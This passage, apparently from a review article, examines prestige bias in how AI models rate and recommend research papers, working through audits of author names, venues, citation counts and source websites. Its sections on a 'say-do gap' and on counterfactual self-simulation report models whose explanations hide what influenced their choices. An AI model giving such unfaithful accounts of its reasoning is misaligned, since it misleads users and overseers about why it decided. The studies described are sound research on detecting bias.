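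Coding agents, which can read and change a whole project, appear to choose from a much wider range of libraries. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 sets of changes that five agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, had proposed to real projects. The agents used 3,988 different outside libraries, which Twist and Zhang contrast with the narrow preferences of models working without a project.

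The projects' human developers had probably already chosen most of those libraries, though. The agents used outside libraries in 5,823 sets of changes but added a new one to the project's list in only 345. Much of the variety among the new libraries came from a few cases in which an agent set up an entire project. All the projects had more than 100 stars, so the study provides little evidence about agents working on obscure software. Its data end in November 2025, before the current generation of agents.

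An agent may use a small library without difficulty in a project that already includes it. Getting an agent to suggest the library for a new project is harder, because the agent has to come up with the name without seeing it in the code.

### What web search changes

Web search lets an assistant find work that the model doesn't remember, but it doesn't fill every gap in the model's memory. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search on 931 papers. They gave the models each paper's title and authors and asked for a complete reference entry. Only 51% of the entries were fully correct. The share of correct details was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022.

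Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. But part of the gap may come from the search tools. GPT-5's training data ended before any of the 2025 or 2026 AI papers appeared, yet it got 60% of the details right for the 2025 papers and only 35% for the 2026 papers. The researchers attribute this drop to search engines that had not yet indexed the newest papers. A new preprint can therefore be missing from both the model's memory and the search results.

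In that experiment the user had already named the paper, so it can't show which papers an assistant would suggest unprompted. Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 live web search in their test of missing citations and report that the model still wrote about earlier work less critically than people do, but that finding is about tone. Neither result shows whether search makes an assistant more likely to suggest obscure papers.

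Search could preserve the preference for famous work if the search engine ranks results by citations. Researchers could test this by making the same requests with search on and off, using an index that includes uncited papers, and counting how many uncited papers the assistant suggests each time.

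## The same manuscript under different authors' names

When a user supplies the full manuscript, an assistant doesn't have to recall the work or guess its quality from who wrote it, but the authors' names might still influence its judgment. Researchers have tested this by giving models the same text under different names. Most of the models favoured prestigious authors, usually by a small margin.

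### Ten papers and forty invented names

In their audit of ten *PNAS* papers, Howell and colleagues paired 40 invented authors with two elite American research universities and two less prestigious ones nearby. They first asked GPT-4o-mini (the July 2024 version) to act as an editor, scoring each paper from 1 to 100 and deciding whether to reject it without review. They then gave it recent *PNAS* abstracts from the same field and asked it to act as a reviewer, providing a score, comments and a recommendation. Including some blinded runs, the experiment produced 402,500 responses.

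The study's claims are weaker in the August 2026 revision than in the first version, from September 2025. The original abstract described a "strong and consistent institutional-prestige bias" and a significantly higher risk of rejection for authors at less prestigious universities. The revision's firmest result is that a less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by about 1% and the reviewer's by 0.6%. The editor's penalty appeared in every field, at 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. For a paper that would otherwise score 80, a 1% penalty is 0.8 points.

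The evidence on rejection is weaker. A less prestigious university raised the share of reviews recommending rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%, which was barely statistically significant, and no single field showed a clear effect. Howell and colleagues ran 65 tests on individual fields. Even if no effect were real, that many independent tests would have a 96% chance of producing at least one false positive, so they applied a stricter standard in the revision. The one result on rejection that met it was that women fared 1.6 percentage points worse, relative to men, at the less prestigious universities than at the elite ones.

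Showing any author line cut recommendations to reject by 1.7 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the average rate of 6.7%, or about a fifth of the 8.2% rate in the blinded runs. This estimate is less certain than the size of the experiment suggests, because only 500 of the 80,500 recommendations came from blinded runs, and about 41 of those were rejections. A rate based on so few responses has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so chance could explain much of the difference. Howell and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.35 points, but they calculated it by grouping responses by author name, and the blinded responses have no names.

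The study also used only ten papers, and thousands of repetitions can't make up for that. A selective journal had already published all ten, and the model, acting as editor, never rejected a physical or social science paper. Howell and colleagues expect names to matter more for weaker or unpublished work, but they didn't test any.

They also looked for a popularity prior by asking another small model, GPT-4.1 nano, to write CVs for the same invented people. It gave authors at the less prestigious universities about 37% as many publications and 26% as many citations as those at the elite ones. A model with this prior might well give their papers lower scores. But a strong prior about an author does not always affect the paper's score, at least from one model to another. The CVs also gave tenure to 55% of men and only 31% of women, while gender barely affected the scores that GPT-4o-mini gave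 to papers.

### Hard and soft ratings

A preference can be too weak to change the score a model gives. In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) looked for such preferences in nine models from 2024 and early 2025. They used 252 submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference, half accepted and half rejected. Each prompt contained the full paper and named one author, from one of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT, or one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as the University of Lagos. Each institution appeared with a man's name and a woman's name typical of its country. Each paper therefore had 16 versions from stronger institutions and 16 from weaker ones, and pairing them gave 256 comparisons.

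The hard rating is the whole number from 1 to 10 that a model gives when it always chooses its most probable output. The soft rating is the average of all ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each:

Soft rating = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 10 × P(10)

Suppose a model reads a paper from MIT and gives a 60% probability to a rating of 7 and 40% to an 8. When the same paper is listed as coming from Lagos, the probabilities are 70% and 30%. The hard rating, which is the most probable one, is 7 both times, but the soft rating, which is the average weighted by probability, is 7.4 for MIT and 7.3 for Lagos. This difference can affect the ratings users get, because chat assistants usually choose their words partly at random. The MIT version would get an 8 in about four conversations out of ten, and the Lagos version in about three.

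The table shows how often each side received the higher rating among accepted papers. Macharla Vasu and colleagues report no soft ratings for Gemini.

| Model and type of rating | Stronger institution higher | Weaker institution higher | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B, hard | 4.3% | 1.5% | 94.2% |
| Ministral 8B, soft | 68.6% | 26.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, hard | 25.2% | 7.4% | 67.4% |

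Between 65% and 97% of each model's hard ratings were ties. On average across the nine models, the stronger institution won about 13% of comparisons and the weaker one 6%.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues' figures for Ministral don't support their conclusion that soft ratings expose a much stronger bias, which later stages of training may have hidden without removing. With ties left out, the stronger institution won 74% of comparisons on hard ratings and 72% on soft ratings, so the model favored it about equally often on both. Soft ratings mainly break ties. They are also recorded to two decimal places, so a lead of 0.01 counts as a win just as a whole point does. The 68.6% shows that the preference was fairly consistent but doesn't measure its size.

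Names and countries changed along with institutions, so it is harder to tell which of these the models responded to. Within a country, though, the same names appeared at both stronger and weaker institutions, and the institution still mattered. With Gemini, papers attributed to two German authors at the Technical University of Munich beat those from weaker institutions in 26% of comparisons, while papers attributed to the same two at the University of Rostock beat those from stronger institutions in only 11%.

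Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly. QwQ 32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, called an MIT affiliation "a good sign" in several reviews. Gemini wrote that a University of Lagos affiliation raised concerns about "potential resource constraints". In one review, QwQ wrote that an unfamiliar Vietnamese university shouldn't bias its judgment, then gave the paper a 6. It had given the MIT version a 7. There were exceptions, including a paper that QwQ rated higher when it was attributed to Savannah State University, after writing that it might be the author's first submission to a top conference.

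Stronger institutions led in win rates by 7.8 points in learning theory, where papers rely heavily on proofs, and by 5.9 points for papers on datasets and benchmarks. This doesn't fit Heesen's advice that names should count in laboratory science but not in mathematics. But with only 12 papers in each area, the order of the two areas could easily change in another sample.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also kept the institution the same and varied the author's record, listing either 100 publications in top venues or none. Every model rated the paper higher for the prolific author in at least a fifth of comparisons, and QwQ, GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small did so in more than 40%. Models rarely rated it higher for the other author. In a similar test, several models often preferred a senior principal investigator to an undergraduate. A long record in top venues is better evidence of quality than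 a university's name, so a reader who can't fully check a paper has some reason to consider the author's record. But a user who asks for an opinion of the paper may not realise that the answer is partly based on that record.

### Famous economists

A particular person's fame can matter more than a university's. In *Can AI Solve the Peer Review Crisis?*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) first tested whether models could judge papers with the names of authors and journals removed. They collected 1,220 economics papers: 1,000 from 100 ranked journals, 100 from unranked journals that charge authors to publish, and 120 fakes written by AI. They asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.3, all released between July 2024 and March 2025, to rate each full paper on a six-point scale from definite rejection to acceptance without changes.

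All four models gave higher ratings to papers from better journals. Papers from unranked journals scored 0.8 to 1.2 points lower than those from the top 25. Gemma's ratings barely varied with the journal's rank when it was given only 1% of the text, but a clear relationship appeared when it was given half or more. This is good evidence that Gemma was using the content.

However, GPT-4o mini may not have been judging quality by content. A journal's rank is itself a reputation cue, and papers in better journals may differ in polish as well as substance. After adjustment for length, the model rated the AI-written fakes about half a point above papers from the top 25 journals. The adjustment is rough because the fakes were much shorter than the real papers, but a careful referee should not have rated the fakes anywhere near that high.

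In the second experiment, Pataranutaporn and colleagues took 330 of the papers and gave the models 27 versions of each. One had no author, 20 carried different names and six carried different universities. Compared with the version without an author, the name of a leading male economist raised the rating by 0.39 points from GPT-4o mini, 0.40 from Gemma and 0.23 from Llama, but had almost no effect on Claude's rating. The names of leading female economists raised the first three models' ratings by less. An MIT affiliation raised all four models' ratings by 0.11 to 0.22 points.

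GPT-4o mini rated papers higher when they carried a famous man's name. The increase was larger than the difference between its ratings of papers from the top 25 journals and papers from journals ranked 51 to 75. It was also about two-thirds of the standard deviation of the model's ratings across all the papers, which makes it much harder to dismiss than a 1% change in score.

Putting an invented name on a paper made no clear difference to its ratings compared with leaving the name off. On this evidence, the models did not penalize authors for being unknown, whereas the human reviewers in the Nobel laureate experiment seem to have done so. An unknown economist would not be penalized if an editor asked a model about one paper at a time, but would be at a disadvantage whenever the editor asked it to compare that paper with one by a famous economist. However, Gemma rated the paper lower when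 it listed a university in Singapore, Thailand or South Africa than when it was anonymous, so an author could do worse with a real affiliation than with none.

### An audit that found no effect

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, found no effect of author identity. The experiment used 165 submissions to ICLR 2026 and two models whose training had ended before the submission dates, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. On a ten-point scale, Qwen's average score was 7.44 for authors at prestigious institutions, 7.43 for blinded papers and 7.38 for authors at obscure institutions. Pixtral's averages, in the same order, were 7.13, 7.11 and 7.08.

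The names may have made no difference to these two models' scores because the models barely distinguished between papers. When they read only the text, their average scores stayed between 7.0 and 7.2 for every group of papers, including those that human reviewers had clearly rejected. Human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 to 6.8. Famous affiliations also didn't make the models less likely to notice errors that Alharbi had planted, but the models missed 88% of those errors under an ordinary review prompt.

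The averages are also closer to the earlier results than they seem. Authors at prestigious institutions scored 0.8% higher than those at obscure ones with Qwen and 0.7% higher with Pixtral, which is close to what Howell and colleagues found with far more responses. Alharbi's obscure institutions were also invented, so the models' training data couldn't have included their reputations. The experiment therefore tested the effect of unfamiliarity, and a real university with a poor reputation might have had a different effect.

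### Newer models

None of these manuscript audits used the models that people rely on in late 2026. Some evidence from newer models suggests that information about an author's background can even favour less prestigious people. AlDahoul and colleagues made models choose whether a person living in the Global North (the richer group of countries) or one living in the Global South should get an article, a dataset or a CV. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the person from the Global South 87% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 81% and GPT-4o 75%. Two small models that can run on a laptop, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3n, did so only 30% and 15% of the time.

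The larger models seemed to respond mostly to need. When a Global South country was ten times richer, their odds of choosing the person from it were about ten times lower. When the two countries had the same income, the estimated chance of choosing the person from the Global South was 48% for Claude, 60% for Gemini and 35% for GPT-4o.

The models didn't consistently favor higher academic rank either. Choosing between an undergraduate, a PhD candidate, a postdoctoral researcher and a professor, GPT-4o chose the PhD candidate in all but one of 1,568 decisions. Claude usually did the same for articles and datasets, but chose the professor 73% of the time for CVs.

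When deciding who should get an article or dataset, the larger models almost always picked the Ethiopian researcher, but an Ethiopian affiliation tended to lower a paper's ratings in the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues. The two studies used different models and different tasks, so they can't show which difference explains the contrast. They do show that a preference measured in one academic setting doesn't reliably predict preferences in another.

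*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) used abstracts instead of full papers and found that venue mattered more than institution across a group of models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The closest test on models from late 2026, Popov's *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), changed only the filename. Popov asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of his own unpublished texts from 0 to 10. The filename was either neutral or named a supposed author, such as "Sergey", "Chen" or "ChatGPT", and each model rated every version 152 times.

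Replacing "Sergey" with "Chen" lowered the average rating from Claude and Gemini by about 0.05 points and made no difference to GPT's. The effects on some individual texts were larger. "Chen" raised Gemini's rating of an exam answer by 0.24 points and lowered its rating of a passage from a book by 0.35. An audit can therefore find almost no average effect even when a name helps one document and harms another. In a small check with Claude, the effect of a label also changed when Popov uploaded the file instead of including its text in the prompt.

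The experiment shows that an author's name still affects how these models judge a text. But neither name was famous and the texts were not research papers, so it can't show whether the models would favour a manuscript from MIT. To learn whether the preference for prestigious authors has shrunk, someone would have to repeat the earlier audits on current models, with full manuscripts and real institutions.

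### Small effects and borderline papers

A university's name changed most scores so little that it would rarely matter for a very good or very bad paper, but it can matter for a paper near a threshold. Suppose an assistant recommends papers that score at least 80 out of 100, and its score for the same paper varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. A paper by an unknown author that averages exactly 80 has a 50% chance of being recommended. If a prestigious university's name adds 0.8 points, that chance rises to 56%. For a paper that averages 90, the same increase raises the chance only from 97.7% to 98.5%.

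Averaging several runs is a common way to deal with such variation, but it reduces only the random part. With 25 runs, the standard deviation falls from 5 points to 1, and the same bonus raises the borderline paper's chance of a recommendation from 50% to 79%. The assistant's scores are more consistent, but the university's name affects the outcome more often.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues had each model rate papers without an author line, set a cut-off for that model based on the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, and then added authors. With Gemini, adding an author from a stronger institution moved 17% of rejected papers above the cut-off, compared with 10% for an author from a weaker one. Among accepted papers, 10% fell below the cut-off with a stronger institution and 17% with a weaker one. Many papers crossed the cut-off with either kind of institution, so the total number of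 changes overstates the effect of prestige. The difference between the two kinds of institution, about seven percentage points in each direction, is a fairer measure.

Someone who asks an assistant about one uncited preprint therefore probably loses little because its author is obscure. The loss is greater when the preprint is close to the line between "worth reading" and "skip it", or when the alternative is by a famous author.

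### Why blinding can leak

Howell and colleagues recommend deleting the author line. They argue that blinding is easier to enforce for a model than for a person because the model sees only the text it is given. But deleting the line does not always blind the model. In their own experiment, GPT-4o-mini could still identify who really wrote six of the ten papers without it.

Howell and colleagues reworded the titles and abstracts to keep the model from recognizing the papers, but it might still have recognized a paper without being able to identify who wrote it. Rewording an abstract can also change how good the paper seems.

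A model may be able to work out who wrote a paper it has never seen. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), models picked the right author from a list of candidates in the same area 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers. A reviewer with a few guesses might give a model such a list, but the figure doesn't mean that a model could name 42% of authors without one.

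Other parts of a manuscript can identify its authors too. Acknowledgements name colleagues and funders, and researchers often cite their own earlier work. Alharbi deleted both the acknowledgements and the reference list for this reason. But removing the references also removes information that a reviewer needs to judge whether the work is new. These deletions don't help if the assistant can search the web, because a search for a preprint's title usually reveals its authors.

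These leaks are likely to favour people who are already well known, because a model's training data contains more of their work and more writing about it. Deleting the name will usually hide who wrote an obscure preprint but may do little to hide who wrote a famous laboratory's paper, so a user who compares the two could wrongly believe that both are anonymous.

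## The same abstract with a different venue and citation count

In the manuscript audits, most author names changed a score only slightly. Venues and citation counts could matter more in a search, where an assistant often has to recommend one of several papers after reading only their abstracts.

### Ten papers and one recommendation

Jinadu and colleagues tested this in *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*. They wrote 250 questions on 25 computer science topics and gave each of eight models ten candidate papers per question. The models saw each paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, as well as its authors' affiliations and h-indices. An author with an h-index of 20 has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each. The model had to recommend the paper that best answered the question and give a short reason.

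The researchers then changed these cues, or labels, but not the titles or abstracts. In the swapped version, they exchanged the labels of prestigious and obscure papers. In the inflated version, they gave better labels to a paper of middling standing. The table shows three of the candidates for one question, "What techniques improve sentiment analysis for product reviews with conflicting opinions?" NAACL and EMNLP are leading conferences on language processing. The authority score combines a paper's labels into one number between 0 and 1.

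| Paper | Version | Venue | Citations | Highest author h-index | Authority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | NAACL | 767 | 167 | 0.91 |
| A | Swapped | Appl. Comput. Eng. | 60 | 7 | 0.16 |
| B | Original | Appl. Comput. Eng. | 60 | 7 | 0.16 |
| B | Swapped | NAACL | 767 | 167 | 0.91 |
| C | Original | EMNLP | 22 | 4 | 0.37 |
| C | Inflated | EMNLP | 110 | 77 | 0.74 |

If a model recommends A in the original version and B in the swapped one, it has changed its answer even though it read the same ten abstracts both times.

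Across the eight models, swapping labels changed 39.2% of recommendations and inflating them changed 21.7%. Recommendations from the three models that Jinadu and colleagues class as frontier models changed less often. Swapping changed 22.4% of recommendations from GPT-5.4, 24.8% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26.9% from Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 33% to 63% from the five small open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models.

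A changed recommendation isn't always worse, because a model that has read only an abstract has some reason to consider reputation, as the weighting rule implies. The experiment can show that models respond to the labels, but not how often this leads a user to a weaker paper, because nobody judged which of the ten papers best answered each question.

### How much of the change comes from the labels

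A model can also give different answers to the same prompt. Jinadu and colleagues left the models on their default settings, which usually allow some randomness, and ran each combination of question, version and instruction only once, so they can't tell how many recommendations would have changed even if the prompt had stayed the same. Their significance test doesn't solve this, because it compares the rate of change with zero, and randomness alone would produce a rate above zero.

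Experiments in other fields suggest that the random part could be large. In *Instability Floors* (2026), Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues had an AI agent make decisions about 16 invented patients and ran each case ten times with nothing changed. Two runs of the same case disagreed on 8.7% of decisions, with a range of 2.5% to 23.7% across six models. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) describes a task closer to choosing a paper, in which models repeatedly picked one hotel from the same list. The least consistent model made its most common choice 81% of the time. If its other choices all went to one rival hotel, two runs would disagree 31% of the time (2 × 0.81 × 0.19). Models that ran on a company's servers nearly always repeated their choice, so randomness is probably a bigger problem for Jinadu and colleagues' small models, which also had the highest rates of change.

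A model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still change its answer after a trivial edit. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) found that changing a patient's gender altered 14.9% of a model's answers to medical questions, while rewording one sentence altered 14.1%. A good control for the paper experiment would therefore swap the venues and citation counts of two papers with equal standing.

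The rate of change can also hide a real effect. For a choice between two options, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

Expected rate of change = average random rate + (shift in probability)²

Suppose better labels raise a paper's chance of a recommendation from 50% to 60%. Two runs with the original labels would differ 50% of the time, and two runs with the better labels 48% of the time, for an average of 49%. A run with the original labels and a run with the better ones would differ 49% + 0.1², or 50%, of the time. That is only one percentage point above the average, even though the paper's chance of a recommendation rose by ten.

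Looking at which papers gain and lose recommendations is more informative, because randomness moves recommendations in both directions and, on average, leaves each group's share unchanged. In Jinadu and colleagues' experiment, the papers with the best real labels made up 30% of the candidates and got 52.1% of the recommendations. When the labels were swapped, those papers' share fell to 32.5%, while the share for papers with the poorest real labels rose from 11.8% to 20.2%.

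With about 6,000 runs of each version, a fall of 19.6 points is far too large to be chance. Averages like these tend to vary much less than individual answers. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), an audit of models' moral choices, repeating the baseline moved the averages by only 1.1 to 2.5 points, while the influences being tested moved them by 12.3 to 17.7.

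If randomness leaves the shares unchanged, the fall means that labels changed at least 19.6% of recommendations, half of the 39.2% headline figure. The other half could come from labels, randomness or both.

The inflated version points to a similar figure. Its 21.7% rate of change includes both the random part and any effect of the inflated labels, so the random part is probably no larger than that. If so, the labels account for at least 17.5 points of the swapping result. The same subtraction leaves 10 to 13 points for each of the three frontier models.

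A preference for prestige is compatible with the finding that only 40.9% of the changes under swapping led to a paper with a higher authority score. The models had mostly started with prestigious papers, and even a random move away from one usually leads to a paper with a lower score, so chance alone would produce less than half. The comparison may also use the score that the abandoned paper had before the swap. In that case, a model that moved from A to B in the example would have gone from 0.91 to 0.91, and a move to almost any other paper would count as a decrease.

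Evidence that inflated labels attract recommendations is weaker. When labels were inflated, 68.2% of the changes in recommendations were to a paper with a higher score, but models chose inflated papers only 27.1% of the time, compared with the 25.6% that Jinadu and colleagues expected from chance. That baseline is odd, because they describe inflating just one paper in each set of ten, which random picking would select only 10% of the time. Qwen 2.5, a small model, chose inflated papers 36.5% of the time, while GPT-5.4 and Claude chose them 23.6% of the time, slightly less than expected. Much of the change in GPT-5.4's and Claude's recommendations under inflation may therefore be random.

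Poor labels thus appear to have hurt prestigious papers a lot, while extra citations and a higher h-index helped papers in the middle only a little. One possible reason is that inflation could leave a paper's venue unchanged, as it did for paper C in the example.

### Which label matters most

Jinadu and colleagues first ran a pilot in which all ten candidates had the same title and abstract and only the labels differed. They used the results to estimate how much each label affected the choice, expressed as weights that add up to 1.

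| Label | Weight |
|---|---|
| Venue | 0.35 |
| Median h-index of the authors | 0.29 |
| Highest h-index among the authors | 0.19 |
| Citations | 0.14 |
| Affiliation | 0.03 |

The tiny weight for affiliation fits the small effects of university names in the manuscript audits. An author's publication record had much more influence than their employer.

Venue may not be the strongest cue for every model, however. The pilot covered five topics and three small open-weight models, so it gives no direct evidence about GPT-5.4, Claude or Gemini. The labels together were also weak predictors of which candidate a model chose, even though the candidates otherwise differed only in their position in the list. Position or chance probably decided most of the pilot's choices.

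How much a venue helps also depends on the subject. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models pairs of papers with the same content but different venue labels, and asked which paper to read for a seminar. Models chose the paper labelled *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% of the time when they were about computer vision. This is sensible, because a medical journal's reputation is weak evidence of the quality of computer vision research.

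Not all of the models' preferences made sense. For papers in computational linguistics, they ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist conference on machine translation. In a test with news outlets, they responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether the label gave it in years or as a founding date, though both give the same information. When Khan and colleagues replaced venue names with each venue's H5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite its recent work, the models consistently preferred the higher number. The models were mostly small ones from 2024 and 2025, and the larger ones tended to have stronger preferences.

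### Asking a model to ignore prestige

A user who worries about prestige might tell the assistant to ignore it. Jinadu and colleagues tried two such instructions. In the mild version, they told models to disregard author fame, institutional prestige, h-index and citation counts but didn't mention venue, so a model could follow the instruction and still choose by venue. In the strict version, they added venue to the list and told models to judge only by the abstract.

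The table shows how often swapping labels changed a recommendation under each instruction, and how often models mentioned prestige when they explained their choice.

| Instruction | Recommendations changed by swapping | Explanations mentioning prestige |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.2% | 31.6% |
| Mild | 41.9% | 13.4% |
| Strict | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The mild instruction had a small overall benefit that could be due to chance. It seems to have backfired with the three frontier models, whose rates of change rose by 2.4 to 4.8 points. No single model's increase was statistically significant, but the combined increase of 3.9 points was. The small models' combined rate fell by 5.7 points.

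The strict instruction reduced the rate for all eight models, but it had almost no effect on the inflated version, where the rate went from 21.8% to 21.0%. Jinadu and colleagues conclude that instructions help models resist swapped labels but not inflated ones. Another possible explanation is that most changes under inflation were random, in which case no instruction about prestige could have prevented them.

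Mentions of prestige fell much more than its influence. Jinadu and colleagues call this a "say-do gap" and warn that anyone who checks only the explanations will underestimate the effect of prestige. The size of the gap depends on how many of the changes were random. If 20 percentage points of each rate were random, the strict instruction would have cut the changes caused by labels by about half, from 24.2% to 11.4%, while mentions fell by three-quarters. The mild instruction gives clearer evidence of a gap, because it cut mentions by more than half but, on the same assumption, cut the changes caused by labels by only a tenth.

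Individual models showed the same mismatch. Prestige came up in 8.3% of GPT-5.4's explanations and 17.5% of Claude's, yet swapping labels changed the two models' recommendations about equally often. Venue accounted for less than 3% of all mentions, although it had the largest weight in the pilot. The count of mentions is rough because it includes words such as "impactful" and "recent", which may describe a paper's content or date rather than its standing.

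Asking a model about its preferences is not a reliable check either. Khan and colleagues asked models which sources they considered better, then compared the answers with the sources the models favoured when choosing between texts. The two rankings agreed closely for some models and sources but not for others. In a separate test with real news stories, telling models not to favour any outlet did little to reduce their preferences and sometimes strengthened them.

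The problem extends beyond prestige. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers told models a person's race and gender, then asked what they would have decided without knowing. Asking this didn't remove the bias, and it moved the answers further from those the models gave when they really didn't know. Similarly, a model told to leave prestige out of its explanation may do so and still be unable to work out what it would have chosen without seeing the venue and citation count.

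### When the source outweighs the content

The website that hosts a paper can also be a reputation cue. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and research papers. Each search returned up to ten results with a title, an extract and a web address, and the models couldn't open the pages. Another model judged which of the user's requirements each result met, using only the title and extract with any source names removed. For research, a requirement might be a particular method or subject.

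The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements. They rotated every list so that each result appeared once in each position. They used these comparisons to give each website a preference score, which estimates how many percentage points more often a model selects that website's results than an average website's. The table shows the range of scores across the 12 models for some common sources of research.

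| Website | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| ACL Anthology (language processing papers) | +16 | +47 |
| arXiv (preprints) | +16 | +34 |
| NeurIPS (a machine learning conference) | +13 | +34 |
| ScienceDirect (journal articles) | −1 | +18 |
| ResearchGate (a network for researchers) | −11 | +19 |
| GitHub (software) | −10 | +19 |
| Medium (blog posts) | −26 | −5 |
| Reddit (discussions) | −38 | −21 |

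An uncited preprint on arXiv therefore starts with an advantage over many other search results. Jinadu and colleagues' scale puts preprints at the bottom for prestige, but it compares them with published papers, while the websites averaged here include blogs and forums. arXiv also hosts copies of papers that leading conferences have accepted. An unpublished idea on Medium doesn't appear alongside such papers, and every model selected results from Medium less often than average.

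These preferences can outweigh how well a result fits the request. Song and colleagues looked at pairs in which one result met every requirement the other met, plus one more, and the model selected only one of the two. When the weaker result came from a website the model preferred and the better one from a website it tended to avoid, the model chose the weaker result 68% of the time. It did so only 2% of the time when the websites were reversed, and 19% when it had no clear preference between them. These are medians across models and types of search. For research papers, the first figure ranged from 48% to 70%. Missing one requirement is a substantial failing, since a typical request for a paper had only two or three.

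The 68% figure doesn't isolate the effect of a website's name. The researchers used the same runs to identify each model's preferred websites and to count these wins. A model could also prefer a website because its extracts are clearer, or because its papers are better in ways that the list of requirements missed.

In a separate experiment, Song and colleagues isolated the effect of the source's name. They took pairs of results that met the same requirements, removed any mention of the source from the text and swapped the web addresses. In the research searches, a paper won 54% to 61% of the time with the preferred address and 39% to 46% with the other, depending on the model. The address matters, but these differences are much smaller than the gap between 68% and 2%. The address had more influence in shopping, where a product with the preferred one won 60% to 82% of the time.

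Websites that models preferred also tended to have results that met more of the users' requirements, so a website's name gives some information about the quality of its results. Song and colleagues showed how training could turn this correlation into a preference for the name itself. They invented pairs of retailers and trained three small models to choose the better of two products. In one version, the better product came from a particular retailer in 80% of the examples. The models then chose that retailer 70% to 75% of the time when two new products met the same requirements. When each retailer's name appeared equally often on the better product, the models showed no preference.

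The models had learned to use a name as a shortcut, although nobody had rewarded them for favouring it, and they kept using it when it no longer helped. Models could come to favour leading venues in the same way if their training repeatedly links those venues with better papers, but this experiment can't show how existing models acquired their preferences.

### Filling gaps with reputation

A model may rely more on the source when a result leaves out something the user asked about. In one example from Song and colleagues, a user wanted children's clothing for under $50, and neither of two listings gave a price. The model chose the Walmart listing over the eBay one, citing "typical Walmart pricing" in place of an actual price.

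The researchers tested whether five models preferred certain retailers because they were guessing prices from the retailer's name. They used pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a retailer the model preferred and one from a retailer it avoided. Adding the same acceptable price to both listings weakened the preference in all five models, as expected if they had been guessing.

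| Model | Chose preferred retailer originally | After adding the same price to both |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 68.8% | 64.9% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 66.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 96.4% | 93.6% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 87.6% | 59.3% |

The effect varied widely. The added price removed about three-quarters of Tulu's preference, measured from an even split, but hardly any of Qwen's. Some of the reduction may have come from making the two listings more alike. Adding an equally long but irrelevant line to both would help separate this from the effect of the price.

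Telling models that the web address had no relation to the price changed their choices by no more than 1.3 points, but telling them that the avoided retailer was usually cheap reduced the preference by 7 to 23 points. The second instruction works by replacing one assumption with another, and a user would need to know which retailer the model avoids in order to give it.

Abstracts also often leave out how many participants took part, whether the researchers repeated the experiment, or whether the code is public. An assistant might assume that a paper in a leading journal does well on these points and that an unknown preprint does not, but it should drop that assumption once it has the facts.

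If models treat papers as they treated products, supplying those facts should help obscure work. A user could ask the assistant to check the full text for specific details before comparing papers, and an unknown author could put the most important details in the abstract. The price experiment covered only shopping, but researchers could test the idea on papers. They could add the same details about methods to two abstracts, one from a leading venue and one from an unknown venue, and measure whether the preference for the leading venue shrinks.

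## Choosing among papers with reputation hidden

An assistant that can't see a paper's author, venue or citation count may still favour some papers because of what their titles and abstracts say. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this preference is in eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and found that they tended to cite the same papers and neglect the same others.

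### Ten citations from thirty papers

The researchers collected 120 papers on knowledge distillation, a way of training a small model to imitate a larger one. The papers were published between 2015 and 2022 and had 50 to 500 citations each. The researchers gave the models they were testing each paper's real title and abstract, with an invented surname and a random year, but no venue or citation count.

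Each model answered 120 prompts. Half asked for a short review of research on knowledge distillation or model compression, and half for a piece arguing a position on it. Each prompt contained 30 papers drawn at random from the pool of 120 papers, so a typical paper appeared about 30 times. The model could cite at most ten papers per prompt. In a pilot without that limit, models cited 22 to 27 of the 30, and their choices looked no different from random ones.

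To find out what chance alone would produce, Alemohammad and colleagues replaced each model's citations with the same number of random picks from the same 30 papers, and repeated this 150 times. With random picks, the average paper gets about ten citations, and the twelve most cited get about 16 each, together 15.6% of the total.

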